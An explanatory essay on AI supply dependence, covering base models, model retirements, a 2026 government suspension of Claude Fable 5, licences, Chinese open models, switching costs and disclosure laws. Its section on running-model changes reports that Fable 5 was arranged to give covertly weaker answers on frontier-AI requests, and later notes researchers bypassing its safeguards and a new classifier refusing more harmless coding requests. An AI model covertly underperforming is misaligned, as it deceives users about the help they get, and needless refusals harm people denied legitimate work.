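A builder who dislikes a developer's post-training would do best starting from the base model, but closed developers rarely offer it. OpenAI used to sell access to two small base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set their shutdown for September 28, 2026, and suggested replacing them with gpt-5-mini or gpt-5.4-mini, both of which are post-trained. OpenAI had also scheduled gpt-5-mini to shut down on December 11 of that year.

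Developers of open models often publish a "base" version, but many of these have already been trained on instruction data. In the final phases of pre-training, developers now tend to lower the learning rate and change the mix of text, and VentureBeat notes that they typically add instruction data at this point. The model people download has therefore already been trained to answer questions in the style of whoever wrote the example answers.

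Arcee's TrueBase checkpoint, taken after 10 trillion tokens, predates those phases. Arcee also published Trinity-Large-Base, which was trained on all 17 trillion. A copy of its model card on Hugging Face lists no instruction data for that version either, so it's unclear how much less instruction-style text TrueBase was trained on. Arcee may not classify web pages rewritten in question-and-answer form as instruction data. If some of those pages were in the mix from the beginning, even TrueBase was trained on plenty of text in that form.

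The model card recommends the finished base model for fine-tuning, because the final training phases usually improve the results. It recommends TrueBase, the purer checkpoint, for research on pre-training itself.

### Retirement

Hosted models don't last long. The table lists some recent and scheduled shutdowns on the developers' own platforms, with each model's age counted from the date in its name.

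| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 2 months | 15 months |

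OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave customers of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o only three months and didn't explain why. Anthropic promises 60 days in *Model deprecations*. Claude 2 customers had six months in 2025, so the notice has become shorter as more businesses have come to rely on the models.

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are studying. If someone published a bias test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October, outsiders can no longer repeat it on Anthropic's platform, though Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the versions they host. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again eventually.

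Customers who fine-tuned a hosted model lose more. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. Their existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted if OpenAI retired it. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-4.1 mini to shut down on January 14. It may sell dedicated capacity to some customers after a shutdown date, but a small developer probably can't count on that.

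### Changes to a running model

The company that hosts a model can also change what customers can do with it. In October 2026, a new version of Anthropic's interface dropped the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Anthropic advises customers to steer the model with prompts instead.

A more serious case came with the release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document that sets out its safety testing. Anthropic had arranged for the model to give weaker answers, without telling users, to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. For requests about cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, Fable openly passed the user to a weaker model.

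Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect 0.03% of traffic, but the affected users included the people most likely to build a competing model. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limit visible. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

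Developers also ration their models. When Fable 5 came back after a suspension in July, some subscribers could use it for only half their weekly allowance and, after the first week, had to pay for it with credits. Anthropic also requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic suspended access because of an export control directive it received from the US government on June 12. The directive barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5*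 (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that the finding didn't justify a recall because other public models could find the same flaws. It also trained a new classifier to block the technique, though this meant refusing harmless coding requests more often.

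The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the US Commerce Secretary confirmed the change. Customers had been without the model for 19 days. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, so the government gained more influence over releases.

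Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't cover. But they could not keep the model they had chosen, even though most customers' conduct was not in question. A government could not have shut off an open model this way, because copies would have been running on computers that neither the government nor the developer controlled.

### Licences

Anyone who downloads a model still has to follow its licence. DeepSeek releases V4's weights and code under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, including sale. Customers who use the same model through DeepSeek's API must instead accept the company's terms of service.

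Other licences impose more conditions. The Llama 3.1 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which in practice singled out Meta's largest competitors. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

A permissive licence protects a builder's right to use the version it has, but the developer can keep the next version closed. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told VentureBeat that the company started making its own base models because Western companies had stopped releasing the open models it depended on, and some of its large customers couldn't use Chinese ones.

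### Products built on Chinese models

Many American companies do use them. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without saying which model it was built on. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company, which confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also built Composer 2.5 from K2.5, by further pre-training it on code and then applying reinforcement learning.

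A Cursor vice-president said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2. If Epoch AI's estimate of $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for that base model, Moonshot's K2.5, is right, Cursor added about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would cost at least $28 million at the rental price used earlier. Cursor therefore did far more than rebrand K2.5, but users of Composer 2 didn't know at launch who had made the model's pre-training choices, and Cursor itself could not inspect Moonshot's training text.

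Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they name. Seven of its ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese with open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). OpenRouter's customers are probably more price-conscious than most, so these rankings are weak evidence about the whole market.

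The US government has spent much of 2026 debating what to do about Chinese AI. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would in effect block Americans from using their technology without a licence. By July 2026 officials were also weighing limits on government purchasing and public warnings about cybersecurity. The immediate cause was the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which alarmed some of them.

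Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban on these models would be hard to enforce because anyone can download the weights. This argument is stronger for hobbyists than for companies like Airbnb, because large companies and cloud providers generally obey the law. A ban would therefore reach most commercial use even if thousands of copies stayed on private computers.

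By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer of open models to the list for allegedly distilling American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach of purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. In November officials were considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Under the rule, customers would learn which country a base model came from but nothing about its training data.

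### Whether customers can switch

The usual reply is that customers can go elsewhere if a developer raises prices or retires a model too soon, and that developers know this.

Falling prices support the reply. Mozilla finds that the cheapest model at GPT-4's level became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, or roughly three times cheaper each year. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a price cut from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Competition also affects access. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but in July 2026 it decided to include the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (*Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, 2026) attributes the decision to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps from Kimi.

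Some of the pressure comes from open models that the customer never adopts. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open models limit what closed developers can charge even without winning much of the market. Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* said that open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI had helped businesses contain their costs.

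In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times. V4's licence lets any other company host the model, so customers could leave DeepSeek and keep using V4. Customers of a model with closed weights can switch hosts this way only if the developer has licensed another host.

Many developers use more than one model. In Mozilla's survey, 50% used both open and closed models, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed models. Someone who uses both Claude and GPT would count as using only closed models, so the share with several suppliers is probably higher than 50%. Google's new Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job. Patience notes that whoever makes that choice owns the relationship with the customer, so a business that stops depending on one model maker may come to depend on the company that chooses models for it.

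Switching models can take work, because a prompt that works on one model may fail on another. In Mozilla's survey, 18% of respondents had trouble integrating open models with existing systems, 18% had trouble evaluating or comparing them, and 27% cited computing costs. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, which Mozilla attributes more to the tools than to the models' abilities.

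Frequent model retirements give customers regular chances to leave, because they have to test a replacement each time. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 a month on Fable 5 and could use an open model instead at 30% of the price. Mozilla found about that price difference for an open model that scored nearly as well. If switching takes $50,000 of staff time, the firm saves $7,000 a month and recovers the cost in just over seven months. Part of that $50,000 is money it would soon have spent anyway, on testing a replacement when Fable 5 shuts down.

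Large customers have more leverage than start-ups. Patience reports that two of them supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic would take a threat to leave from either one seriously. A start-up can also leave, but its departure would have little effect on Anthropic.

Competition seems to constrain developers fairly well on price and access, but much less on training data. Customers can't choose the supplier with the better data if no supplier describes its data, and switching suppliers won't remove a bias that all the leading models share.

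### What outsiders can see

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies each year on 100 questions about what they disclose. The newest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies and gives an average score of 41. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024. It finds that companies disclose the least about training data, training computation and how people use their models.

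The fall is partly due to a harder test, because the researchers raised the standard for several questions and added new ones. But companies also became less willing to take part. Of those the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report on their own practices in 2024, and 30% did in 2025. Google, OpenAI and four others scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and design.

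| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand disclosure. The five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, all among the five, scored in the bottom half, so a developer that publishes a model's weights may still not explain how it trained the model.

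Mozilla reached a similar conclusion when it examined sixteen notable open releases. None described its training data in the detail that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The definition doesn't require the data itself, only enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can meet this requirement, and Mozilla cites the Swiss public model as an example.

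Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argue that even full disclosure would leave most of the power with the companies that already hold it. Openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a system, but it does not give them chips, skilled staff or a way to reach customers. Companies that have those things can profit from what outsiders build on their open models and tools. The prominence of computing costs in Mozilla's survey fits this argument.

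They are right about control of the industry, but openness matters more for how much a single builder depends on one supplier. Someone who had built on a downloaded copy of Kimi in June 2026 still needed to rent a server, but would have kept their model even under an order like the one that stopped Fable 5.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring disclosure from developers of base models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. The developers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

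The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At the rental price used earlier, that much computation costs about $160,000. The threshold is only an indication, and a model above it doesn't count as general-purpose if it does a single narrow task.

The Act itself sets the second threshold, $10^{25}$ FLOP, and presumes that a model above it poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. Computation is a crude measure of risk, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training falls 3% below the threshold while many weaker models are above it. Post-training probably takes V4-Pro over the threshold, because the guidelines count that computation too.

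Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. The official template asks for the names of large public datasets and the top 10% of website domains the developer collected from, ranked by how much text they supplied. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers need only report the amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B and V4-Pro would both fall in the highest range, though V4-Pro was trained on more than twice as much text.

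Developers must also tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, where the training data came from and how it was selected. The Act exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. A builder who downloads a small open model may therefore be entitled to less information than a paying customer of a closed one, although the public summary requirement applies to both.

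Someone who modifies a model can become responsible under the same law, but only for the modification. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original model. For V4-Pro's base model, that is $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or training on about 11 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take 0.003% of the original computation, so hardly any ordinary builder comes close. Cursor would exceed the threshold, because its own training took about three times as much computation as the base model. If a builder can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or one-third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

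California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, applies regardless of how much computation was used in training. It covers generative AI systems that developers have offered to Californians or substantially modified since 2022. The developer must post a summary of the system's training data on its website. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them and whether it used synthetic data.

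The California law counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works. A start-up that adapts Qwen for sale could therefore have to disclose training data in California, which the European rule would never require it to do. The duty covers data that the developer itself used, so the start-up could probably describe its own examples and leave out Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens.

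Neither law makes a developer publish how heavily it trained on each source, which OpenAI did disclose for GPT-3.
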